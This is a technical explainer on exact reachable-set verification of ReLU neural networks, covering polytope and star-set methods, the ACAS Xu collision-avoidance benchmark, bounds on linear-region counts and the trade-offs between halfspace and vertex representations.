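# Exact reachable-set computation for neural networks with polytopes and star sets

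## What is the exact reachable set of a neural network?

The exact reachable set of a neural network is the set of all outputs, and only those outputs, that the network can produce from a given region of inputs. Exact methods compute it by passing the whole region through the network layer by layer, whereas ordinary testing runs one input at a time. An engineer can then check whether the reachable set contains any outputs marked as dangerous. If it contains none, the network is proven safe for every input in the region, even though there are infinitely many. Otherwise, the same computation can be used to find the inputs that produce the dangerous outputs.

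No amount of testing can prove that a neural network is safe. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Reluplex* with a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Earlier certification work had tested that system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a neural network that passed them all could still fail between the tested points.

The method needs networks made of linear pieces, and the standard case is the ReLU network. Such a network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer applies an affine map (it multiplies the list by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of biases $b$) and then applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to every entry:

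$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell\, z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell).$$

Each entry is one neuron. A neuron is on when its input is positive, and it passes that input along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. The kink at zero is the only nonlinearity, and it causes nearly all the difficulty of the subject. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that $\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + y$, so the max-pooling layers of image classifiers also fit this scheme, though smooth activation functions such as tanh do not.

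### The verification question

Write $F$ for the function that the network computes and $\mathcal{X}$ for the input set, the region of inputs under study. It might hold every sensor reading in which another aircraft is close and dead ahead, or every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel. The reachable set, in the definition of Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, is the set of all outputs that the network produces from it:

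$$F(\mathcal{X}) = \{\, F(x) : x \in \mathcal{X} \,\}.$$

The unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the outputs that the property forbids. Verifying the property means checking whether $F(\mathcal{X}) \cap \mathcal{U}$ is empty. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) pose the problem this way in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*. If the intersection is not empty, they also want a counterexample, which is an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lies in $\mathcal{U}$.

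Computing with these sets requires a finite description of them, which polytopes provide. Here, a polytope is a bounded region defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, such as a triangle, a cube, or a flat-sided convex body in fifty dimensions. The input set is normally a single polytope. The unsafe set is often a union of several, because a property may forbid several different things. The reachable set of a ReLU network is also a finite union of polytopes, though there may be very many of them.

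Linear programs (LPs) are the main tool for answering questions about a polytope. An LP is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function over all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. On a bounded polytope, an LP solver either returns the best value and a point that attains it, or reports that no point satisfies all the inequalities. The best value can be, for example, the largest input that a certain neuron can receive. An LP solver can also determine whether a polytope of outputs intersects an unsafe polytope, by checking whether any point satisfies the inequalities of both.

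Verification methods differ in which of their answers can be trusted. A method is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always settles whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known complete method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The literature uses these terms in slightly different ways. Xiang and colleagues call their algorithm sound for both its "safe" and its "unsafe" answers, whereas Liu and colleagues would count the reliability of an "unsafe" answer under completeness.

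An over-approximation contains every reachable output and possibly some unreachable ones. If it misses the unsafe set, the true reachable set does too, and the network is safe. If it overlaps the unsafe set, the network may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network never produces. A method that relies on one over-approximation is therefore sound but not complete. An exact set contains exactly the reachable outputs, so an overlap with the unsafe set always means a real violation. Unlike an over-approximation, random sampling finds only reachable outputs, but it can miss any number of them.

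### A network small enough to work by hand

Take the network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1 \le 1,\quad -1 \le x_2 \le 1.$$

Suppose a network has two inputs, one layer of two ReLU neurons, and an output that adds the two neurons' values. Suppose also that any output of 3 or more is unsafe.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to bound $y$. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the formula. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so their sum satisfies $0 \le y \le 4$. This interval overlaps the unsafe outputs, so the analysis raises an alarm.

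The alarm is false. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ equals the largest of $0$, $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Here these are $0$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1$, and none of them can exceed 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. The network outputs 0 at $(-1, 0)$ and 2 at $(1, 0)$, and since it is continuous, it takes every value in between. The exact reachable set is therefore the interval from 0 to 2, which lies entirely below 3, so the network is safe.

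The error came from interval arithmetic treating the two neurons as independent. An output of 4 would need both $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 2$, so $x_1 = 2$, which is outside the input set. In the plane of the two neuron inputs, the reachable points fill a diamond with corners at $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$. Interval arithmetic replaces this diamond with the square $[-2, 2]^2$, which has twice the area and includes the unreachable corner $(2, 2)$ that gives the output of 4. In a deep network, the enlarged set becomes the input to the next layer, where interval arithmetic enlarges it further.

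An LP solver can do the exact reasoning mechanically, one combination of on and off neurons at a time. When both neurons are on, $y = 2x_1$. Maximising $2x_1$ subject to the limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the conditions $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ gives 2, reached at points such as $(1, 0)$. If we add the constraint $2x_1 \ge 3$, the LP has no solution.

The crude bound is still useful. If the unsafe outputs had begun at 5, interval arithmetic would have proved safety in a few additions, and the exact computation would have been unnecessary. If they had begun at 1.5, the violation would have been real, with $(1, 0)$ as a counterexample. But the interval from 0 to 4 includes unsafe outputs whether the threshold is 1.5 or 3, so someone with only that interval cannot tell the real violation at 1.5 from the false alarm at 3.

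### ACAS Xu, the standard benchmark

Much of the evidence about exact methods comes from one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified avionics hardware, and then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. The networks only approximate the table, so someone has to check that their advice is still sensible.

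In the set-up Katz and colleagues describe, seven quantities determine the advice. Two of them, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds), select one of 45 networks. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest.

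There are ten properties, each a box of inputs (or, in one case, two boxes) together with a condition on the scores. Four of them show the range:

- Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away (about 56,000 feet or more) and much slower than one's own aircraft. The score for "clear of conflict" must not rise above 1,500. The unsafe set is a single halfspace, and the property applies to all 45 networks.
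- Property 3 concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and closing fast. "Clear of conflict" must not be the best advice. An output is unsafe if that score is at or below each of the other four, so the unsafe set is a polytope with four inequalities. The property covers 42 networks. It leaves out the three in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost.
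- Property 7 requires that one network, the one for a previous "clear of conflict" and 100 seconds of remaining vertical separation, never advise a strong turn. The unsafe set is a union of two polytopes, one for strong left and one for strong right.
- Property 9 concerns a slow, oncoming intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away and slightly to the right, after a previous advisory of weak right. The network must switch to strong left. An output is unsafe as soon as any one of the other four scores is lower.

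The size of the input box matters at least as much as the condition on the outputs. Property 3 covers a very small part of the input space, while property 7 allows any bearing, any relative heading, every distance up to 60,760 feet and wide ranges of speed. In 2017 the Reluplex solver, which searches for one violating input instead of computing a reachable set, proved property 3 on all 42 of its networks, property 9 on its one network and property 1 on 41 of 45. It ran out of time on property 7. Later work often runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks regardless of the original restrictions, which produces the 180 benchmark instances of Bak and colleagues.

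A proof of any of these properties covers only the network's advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following that advice avoids the collision.

### From polytopes to star sets

In December 2017, Xiang and colleagues carried unions of polytopes through a ReLU network and stressed that the result was the exact reachable set. They demonstrated the method on a small random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. Computing its reachable set, a union of 1,250 polytopes, took about 21 minutes on a laptop, or 12 minutes with four cores in parallel. All 8,000 sampled outputs fell inside the computed set, but this check could have revealed only missing regions, not superfluous ones, so the claim of exactness depends on their proof. Affine maps of polytopes stored as inequalities are slow to compute in high dimensions. Star sets address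 this by describing a polytope through a centre, some basis vectors and inequalities on their coefficients. Bak and Duggirala had used them to analyse large linear dynamical systems, and in 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied them to neural networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Two tools grew out of this work, NNV and nnenum, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank fifth and sixth of seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with ACAS Xu still among the benchmarks. By then both tools combined exact sets with faster over-approximations.

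The false alarm in the small example also occurs on networks of realistic size in the 2019 experiments. Tran and colleagues tested property 3 on eleven ACAS Xu networks, all of which satisfy it. An over-approximation with zonotopes, which are affine images of boxes, took about a tenth of a second or less per network on one core but returned "unknown" for seven of the eleven. The exact star-set computation proved all eleven safe in 6 to 44 seconds each, using 90 cores of a 96-core Amazon cloud machine. A tighter over-approximation, which keeps one star set per layer, also proved all eleven safe, in 6 to 8 seconds on a single core, so this property did not require the exact set. Property 2 takes the same inputs as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score. On one of the five networks tested for it, even the tighter over-approximation was undecided, while the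 exact computation proved the property in 77 seconds.

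## Why does the reachable set break into pieces, and how many are there?

A ReLU network is nonlinear only because its neurons switch between on and off, so fixing every neuron's state makes the network an affine map. A path, which much of the literature calls an activation pattern, assigns on or off to each of the network's $N$ neurons.

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, write this map out layer by layer. Let $D_\ell$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer $\ell$ that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Along the path, the layer computes $z_\ell = D_\ell(W_\ell z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$, with no maximum left in the formula. Substituting each layer into the next gives $z_\ell = A_\ell x + c_\ell$, where

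$$A_\ell = D_\ell W_\ell A_{\ell-1}, \qquad c_\ell = D_\ell\,(W_\ell c_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

starting from the identity matrix and the zero vector.

An input follows a given path if each neuron receives a positive value where the path has it on, and a negative or zero value where the path has it off. Since the earlier layers are affine along the path, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in $x$. At exactly zero both settings give the same output, so the boundary can go on either side. The inputs in $\mathcal{X}$ that satisfy all $N$ inequalities form the path's linear region $R_p$, which is a polytope because it is the intersection of the polytope $\mathcal{X}$ with $N$ half-spaces. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such inequalities, plus ten for the sides of the input box, all in five variables.

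An affine map sends a polytope to a polytope: the images of the corners span the result. So each non-empty linear region produces one polytope of outputs, a piece. Every input follows some path, and therefore

$$F(\mathcal{X}) = \bigcup_p \{\, A_p x + c_p : x \in R_p \,\},$$

where $A_p$ and $c_p$ describe the whole network along path $p$. The union is finite because there are only finitely many paths.

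### The four regions of the example network

In the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the first neuron switches along the line $x_2 = -x_1$ and the second along $x_2 = x_1$. These two diagonals cut the input square into four triangles that meet at the origin.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Corners of the linear region | Output | Piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | $2x_1$ | 0 to 2 |
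| on | off | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| off | on | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| off | off | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | the point 0 |

The linear regions share only their borders, but three of the four pieces are the same interval, and the fourth is a point in that interval. Pieces can overlap like this because a network may map different inputs to the same output.

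The pieces can also be flat. Each input gives a pair of neuron outputs, which the network then adds. Where both neurons are on, these pairs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Where only the first is on, the second value is always zero, so a triangle of inputs collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The region with both neurons off collapses to a single point. In general, if a path has only $k$ neurons on in some layer, the set has at most $k$ dimensions from that layer onwards.

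In this example the segments lie along the edges of the triangle, so the union happens to be convex, but in general it need not be. A network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two outputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has an L-shaped reachable set, with one arm from the origin to (1, 0) and the other from the origin to (0, 1). This set is not convex, because the network can produce both tips but not the point (½, ½) halfway between them. With a single output, the reachable set is always an interval and therefore convex. With two or more outputs, it can bend or even enclose a hole, and in those cases no single polytope describes it exactly.

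### Bounds on the number of pieces

An exact algorithm finds the pieces by taking the neurons in order and checking which signs each neuron's input can have on the current set. If the sign never changes, the set stays whole. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the set in two where the input is zero and continues with both parts. In the example network, the first neuron cuts the square into two triangles, and the second cuts each triangle in two.

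If each of the $N$ neurons split every set, the number of sets would double $N$ times, giving a crude upper bound of $2^N$ pieces. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Most of those paths are impossible because their inequalities contradict one another. In the first layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane of the input space (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). Suppose three neurons switch along lines that form a triangle. The neurons have eight on/off combinations, but the lines create only seven regions, because no point is on the outer side of all three.

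The general bound comes from adding hyperplanes one at a time. Let $r(N, n)$ be the largest number of regions that $N$ hyperplanes can make in $n$ dimensions. The newest hyperplane is itself a space of $n - 1$ dimensions, which the older ones cut into at most $r(N-1, n-1)$ parts, and each of those parts divides one existing region in two. So $r(N, n) \le r(N-1, n) + r(N-1, n-1)$. Binomial coefficients obey the same rule, and the result is the bound that Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use:

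$$r(N, n) \le \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{N}{i}.$$

For one layer of 50 neurons with five inputs, the sum is 2,369,936, whereas $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$. The sum is so much smaller only because there are few inputs. With $n$ fixed, it grows roughly like $N^n/n!$, but once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, it equals $2^N$. This is the case for an image classifier with 784 pixels and 50 neurons in its first layer.

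Inside a single first-layer region, the inputs of the second-layer neurons are affine functions of $x$, so these neurons also switch along hyperplanes of the input space. The hyperplanes differ from region to region, so over the whole input space a second-layer neuron switches along a surface that is flat within each region and bends at the borders. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a case with two inputs in which three first-layer neurons make seven regions. The bent line of one second-layer neuron crosses six of them and splits each in two, which raises the total to thirteen.

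*On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the number of regions after each layer as the total number of parts into which that layer's neurons cut the previous layer's regions. Each layer of an ACAS Xu network can cut a region into at most 2,369,936 parts, so six layers can produce at most $2{,}369{,}936^6$ regions, or about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$.

That bound is far below $2^{300}$ but still loose. For example, if only three of the 50 first-layer neurons are on in a region, the next layer receives a set of at most three dimensions and can cut it into at most 20,876 parts. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that Serra and co-authors published tighter bounds in 2018.

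### How bad it can get

No refinement of the upper bounds will make them small, because some networks really do have exponentially many regions. One with a single input between 0 and 1 shows how. Let each layer receive a number $t$ and pass on

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as $t$ goes on to 1. The layer folds the interval in half and stretches it to its old length. Whatever the next layer does to the folded interval, it does to both halves of the original, so each layer doubles the number of regions. Twenty layers of two neurons make $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. The same 40 neurons in one layer could make no more than 41.

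The output pieces of this network also overlap completely. Each of its more than a million regions maps onto the full interval from 0 to 1, so exact enumeration would return that same interval once for every region.

Montúfar and co-authors constructed networks with exponentially many regions for any number of inputs in 2014. In the form given by *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a network with $n$ inputs and $L$ layers of $w$ neurons can have, up to a constant factor, at least

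$$\left(\frac{w}{n}\right)^{(L-1)n} w^n$$

regions. This is polynomial in the width and exponential in the depth, which *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) describes as evidence that extra depth adds more expressive power than extra width. For the layer sizes of ACAS Xu, the first factor alone is $10^{25}$. Layer sizes therefore cannot explain why anyone manages to enumerate these networks. The explanation has to come from the weights that training produces and from the input set.

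### Counts in trained networks

Published counts of linear regions use different definitions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six in use. Some depend on which neurons are on, and others only on the function the network computes. Defining regions by paths always gives the largest number. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs and two layers of three neurons has seven non-empty paths, two of them on sets with no area, but its function has only three affine pieces. A method that enumerates paths can therefore return more pieces than the function has.

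Hanin and Rolnick (2019) were among those who studied the average number of regions instead of the maximum. Gaines and Bi later trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and listed every region in the whole input space. With five inputs and one layer of 16 neurons, they found 6,885 regions in almost every run, which is exactly the hyperplane bound. Two such layers gave about 269,000 on average, three gave 1.78 million and four gave 5.03 million. So the second, third and fourth layers multiplied the count by about 39, 7 and 3, while the layer-by-layer bound allows a factor of 6,885 for each. Training did not reduce the first layer's count, but neurons in the later layers cut only a fraction of the regions they could have cut.

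These networks had at most 64 neurons and learned an easy task, so the shrinking factors may not hold for larger networks. On a house-price network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions, before the list was complete.

They also proved that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most $2n$ faces, however many neurons the network has. An ACAS Xu region is defined by 300 inequalities, but on average over the whole input space, at most ten of them form part of its boundary and the rest are redundant.

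### Only the regions inside the input set count

Verification rarely concerns the whole input space. Regions outside $\mathcal{X}$ contribute no outputs, and a neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout $\mathcal{X}$ never causes a split. If the inputs of only $k$ neurons change sign on $\mathcal{X}$, there are at most $2^k$ pieces.

The example network shows this if we shrink its input set to $0.5 \le x_1 \le 1$ and $-0.25 \le x_2 \le 0.25$. Now $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are both at least 0.25, so both neurons stay on. There is a single region, the output is $2x_1$, and the exact reachable set is the interval from 1 to 2.

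The next table compares the bounds with counts from actual networks. The bounds and Gaines and Bi's count apply to the whole input space. The other counts cover only the regions that intersect a bounded input set.

| Network and input set | Neurons | $2^N$ | Layer-by-layer bound | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: 2 inputs, layers of 10 and 5, a square | 15 | 32,768 | 896 | 41 |
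| Xiang and colleagues: 3 inputs, 7 layers of 7, random weights | 49 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 1,250 |
| Gaines and Bi: 5 inputs, 4 layers of 16, whole space | 64 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ | about 5 million |
| ACAS Xu network 2-8, inputs of property 3 | 300 | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ | 421 |
| ACAS Xu network 3-3, property 9 | 300 | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ | 338,600 |
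| ACAS Xu, property 7 | 300 | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ | hundreds of millions before the search stopped |

The first ACAS Xu figure comes from Tran and colleagues, whose reachable set for network 2-8 consists of 421 star sets. The network has 300 neurons, but just nine that switched freely could produce more sets than that (2^9 = 512). The count for property 9 corresponds to a little over 18 freely switching neurons. Bak and colleagues got that count from both their own program and the older NNV implementation, which is some reassurance that neither program skips paths, although the two share the same basic algorithm.

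Property 7 is the hard case because its input set is the entire input space of the network. Bak and colleagues' search went through hundreds of millions of paths and stopped only because it found a violation. The total number of paths is therefore unknown and could be much larger.

All these ACAS Xu networks have identical layer sizes, so the spread from 421 to hundreds of millions comes from their weights and, probably more, from the sizes of the input boxes. The size of the input set also matters in image classifiers. Tran and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and only 140 neurons, letting every pixel vary by a small amount. Their exact method proved the classification stable for changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel, but larger changes produced too many sets to fit in memory. Bak and colleagues handled image networks with thousands of neurons when the allowed change was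 small enough, but they consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks.

### What NP-completeness implies for enumeration

To prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues encoded a logic problem called 3-SAT in a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. Anyone who could always verify ReLU networks quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The verification problem is also in NP, because a path is a short certificate of a violation. Finding the right path is hard, but once it is known, a single LP confirms that some input on it has an unsafe output.

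The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, and the 421 pieces above show that a particular network can be far from it. As Ferlez and Shoukry point out, the encoding also uses one network input for each variable of the formula, so the theorem doesn't establish how the difficulty grows when the number of inputs is fixed and only the network gets larger. They settled this question for networks with one hidden layer, using an algorithm that lists the regions of the hyperplane arrangement and solves LPs on each. For five inputs, the number of LPs grows at most like the seventh power of the number of neurons. The layer-by-layer bound extends the argument to deeper networks, since it is also polynomial in the width when the number of inputs and the depth are fixed. With five inputs and six layers, however, the exponent is 30, so the bound is of little practical use.

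A polynomial bound in the number of neurons also doesn't make a shallow network an efficient substitute for a deep one. A single layer would need about a million neurons to reproduce the 40-neuron folding network above. Ferlez and Shoukry give the same caveat for the two-level lattice network, a special architecture that they also show how to verify in polynomial time.

Listing all the pieces can be harder than answering the theorem's yes-or-no question. Even if there were a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, listing a million pieces would still take at least a million steps. In the folding network, a solver could decide whether the output can exceed 1 without listing the pieces, because the last layer maps every number between 0 and 1 to a value no greater than 1.

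There is also no efficient general way to learn the number of pieces in advance. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. With two or more hidden layers, and under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count even to within an exponential factor. Even deciding whether such a network computes anything more complicated than a single affine function is NP-hard. In practice, people usually find out how many pieces there are by running the exact computation.

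Each piece takes comparatively little work. Tran and colleagues showed that the final safety check needs one LP feasibility test for each pairing of a piece with an unsafe polytope, and that each test has at most one inequality per neuron beyond those of the input set and the unsafe set. Property 3 on network 2-8 requires 421 of these tests, each with at most 314 inequalities in five variables, in addition to the LPs that decide where to split.

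## Can each piece be stored by its faces or its corners?

A polygon can be described by listing its sides or its corners, and the same choice exists in every dimension. The halfspace description gives a polytope as the solutions of a list of inequalities, $P = \{z : Cz \le d\}$, with one row of $C$ for each face (here, a flat side of the highest dimension, which geometers call a facet). The vertex description lists the corners $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and the polytope is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Each list determines the other, so both are exact, but they make different steps of the computation slow.

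Carrying a piece through a layer takes five operations. The program applies the affine map, finds the smallest and largest value of each neuron's input, splits the set if that range includes both positive and negative values, and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero where its input is negative. It also tests whether sets are empty, for example when it checks whether a piece contains unsafe outputs.

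### The operations on the example network

In the example network, call the two neuron inputs $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $t = x_1 - x_2$. The input square has four inequalities, $-1 \le x_1 \le 1$ and $-1 \le x_2 \le 1$. This map is invertible, with $x_1 = (s+t)/2$ and $x_2 = (s-t)/2$, so substitution turns the four inequalities into

$$s + t \le 2, \quad s - t \le 2, \quad -s + t \le 2, \quad -s - t \le 2,$$

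which describe the diamond with corners $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$. For any invertible matrix $W$ and biases $b$, the same substitution gives $CW^{-1}y \le d + CW^{-1}b$. Splitting is even easier. To cut the diamond where the first neuron switches, the program appends $s \le 0$ to one copy of the list and $s \ge 0$ to the other.

The difficulty comes on the off side, where the ReLU sets $s$ to zero. Many points $(s, t)$ now land on the same point $(0, t)$, so the output no longer determines $s$. The new set contains $(0, t)$ whenever at least one value of $s$ satisfies all five inequalities. The lower limits on $s$ are $t - 2$ and $-t - 2$, and the upper limits are $0$, $2 - t$ and $2 + t$. A suitable $s$ exists exactly when every lower limit is at or below every upper limit, which gives six inequalities. Two always hold, and the other four reduce to $t \le 2$ and $t \ge -2$, each appearing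 twice.

This procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, replaces $p$ lower and $q$ upper limits with $pq$ inequalities, so 100 inequalities can become 2,500 after one elimination, 1,562,500 after two and more than $6 \times 10^{11}$ after three. Nearly all are redundant, and a program can discard them as it goes, but it typically has to solve an LP to check each one.

Any affine map that sends different points of the set to the same place causes this problem. A layer with more neurons than inputs often avoids it. If a map from five inputs to 50 neurons sends no two points to the same place, the program can solve for the inputs and add equations that restrict the set to the map's flat image in the 50-dimensional space. Star sets avoid elimination altogether by storing the map and the inequalities separately.

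The same steps are simple with corners. The off half of the diamond is a triangle with corners $(0, 2)$, $(0, -2)$ and $(-2, 0)$. Setting $s$ to zero overwrites one number in each, which gives $(0, 2)$, $(0, -2)$ and $(0, 0)$. The last point lies between the other two, so it is no longer a corner. Keeping it would only slow down later steps, and one LP can determine whether a point is a weighted average of the others. Finding the range of a neuron's input takes no LP, since a linear function reaches its extremes at corners.

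Splitting is where corners cause trouble. Suppose another neuron switched at $s = 1$. That line separates the corner $(2, 0)$ from the other three. Joining $(2, 0)$ to each of them gives three crossing points, $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$, but only the first two are corners of the new pieces. The third lies on a diagonal. So the program has to know which pairs of corners are joined by edges. For an edge from $v$ to $w$ whose $i$-th coordinates have opposite signs, the new corner is

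$$v + \frac{v_i}{v_i - w_i}\,(w - v).$$

In two dimensions, the edges are obvious from the corners. A five-dimensional box has 496 pairs of corners, but edges join only 80 of them, and a list of corners doesn't record which 80.

| Operation | Halfspace description | Vertex description |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map that merges no points | rewrite each inequality | map each corner |
| Affine map that merges points | eliminate variables, or convert to corners and back | map each corner, then drop points that are no longer corners |
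| Range of one coordinate | two LPs | scan the corners |
| Split where a coordinate is zero | add one inequality to each half | find the edges and cut those that cross |
| Set a coordinate to zero | eliminate one variable | overwrite one number per corner |
| Test for emptiness | one LP | check whether the list has any corners |
| Test for overlap with an unsafe polytope | one LP over the coordinates | one LP over the weights of the corners |

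### How long the lists get

The table doesn't show that the two lists can differ greatly in length in high dimensions. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces and $2^n$ corners. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the box has 10 faces and 32 corners, and both lists are easy to store. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image can vary, the box has 1,568 faces and $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$. That is too many corners for any program to list, so no program can store or propagate the input set in vertex form.

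A polytope can also have far more faces than corners. The cross-polytope is the set of points whose coordinates have absolute values that add up to at most 1. In $n$ dimensions it has $2n$ corners and $2^n$ faces. (The diamond above is the two-dimensional case, with four of each.) It arises as an input set when a property limits the total change over all pixels instead of the change in each pixel. With 784 pixels it has 1,568 corners and $2^{784}$ faces. Adding a variable for each pixel's absolute change makes a short description by inequalities possible, but those inequalities describe a higher-dimensional polytope whose projection is the cross-polytope.

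Converting between the two descriptions can therefore take exponential time, because the output alone may be exponentially long. Polytope software often converts anyway when it has to apply a map that merges points. It computes the corners, maps them, and then computes the faces of their convex hull.

For ACAS Xu, the conversion is feasible. In five dimensions, a polytope with $m$ faces has at most $(m-3)(m-4)$ corners. A linear region of an ACAS Xu network has at most 310 inequalities and therefore at most 93,942 corners. The usual number should be far smaller. Gaines and Bi's average of at most ten faces per region applies to the whole input space, and a region with ten faces has at most 42 corners. Corner methods are a serious option for networks with few inputs, and all the vertex-based systems below focus on such networks.

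### The halfspace algorithm of 2017

Xiang and colleagues used inequalities. For a layer of $n$ neurons, their algorithm goes through all $2^n$ on/off combinations. If $P$ is the diagonal on/off matrix of a combination, the algorithm adds the inequalities

$$(I - P)(Wx + b) \le 0, \qquad P(Wx + b) \ge 0$$

to those of the incoming polytope, drops the combination if no point satisfies them all, and otherwise maps the surviving polytope by $y = P(Wx + b)$. The next layer repeats this for every polytope in the list.

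The final formulas in their paper omit the factor $P$ from the last step, although the derivation includes it. $P$ sets negative values to zero, as the ReLU requires, and this is the operation that halfspaces handle worst. Code that followed the printed formulas would keep those negative values. The experiment's program presumably did set them to zero, since all the sampled outputs fell inside its computed set.

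For the small random network, the algorithm ran in Matlab with the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, a library of polytope operations, on a laptop with 4 GB of memory. The first layer had $2^7 = 128$ combinations, of which 20 produced a polytope. The final answer contained 1,250 polytopes. Because each combination is independent of the others, the algorithm could process them in parallel on several processor cores.

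A layer of 50 neurons has about $10^{15}$ combinations, so a program that tested a million per second would need some 36 years for the first layer of an ACAS Xu network. Nearly all that time would go on empty combinations, because the hyperplane bound allows at most 2,369,936 non-empty ones. Splitting on one neuron at a time avoids this waste because the program never extends a combination that is already empty. The waste comes from testing every combination and is unrelated to the halfspace description, which matters for interpreting the comparison that follows. Liu and colleagues called the 2017 algorithm ExactReach in their survey, and later work has used that name.

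### Propagating corners

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, start from the corners of the input box. For each layer, their algorithm

1. maps every corner by the weights and biases;
2. finds the edges;
3. computes the points where the edges cross the hyperplanes on which a neuron switches;
4. adds the origin if the polytope contains it;
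5. sorts all these points by the signs of their coordinates, so that each group belongs to one on/off combination;
6. applies the ReLU to every point and drops those that are no longer corners.

The second step tests whether each pair of corners is joined by an edge. Two corners are joined exactly when their midpoint is not a weighted average of the corners left after removing one of the two. In a square, the test correctly rejects a diagonal because its midpoint is also the midpoint of the other diagonal. Each pair requires solving a small optimisation problem, so the work grows at least with the square of the number of corners.

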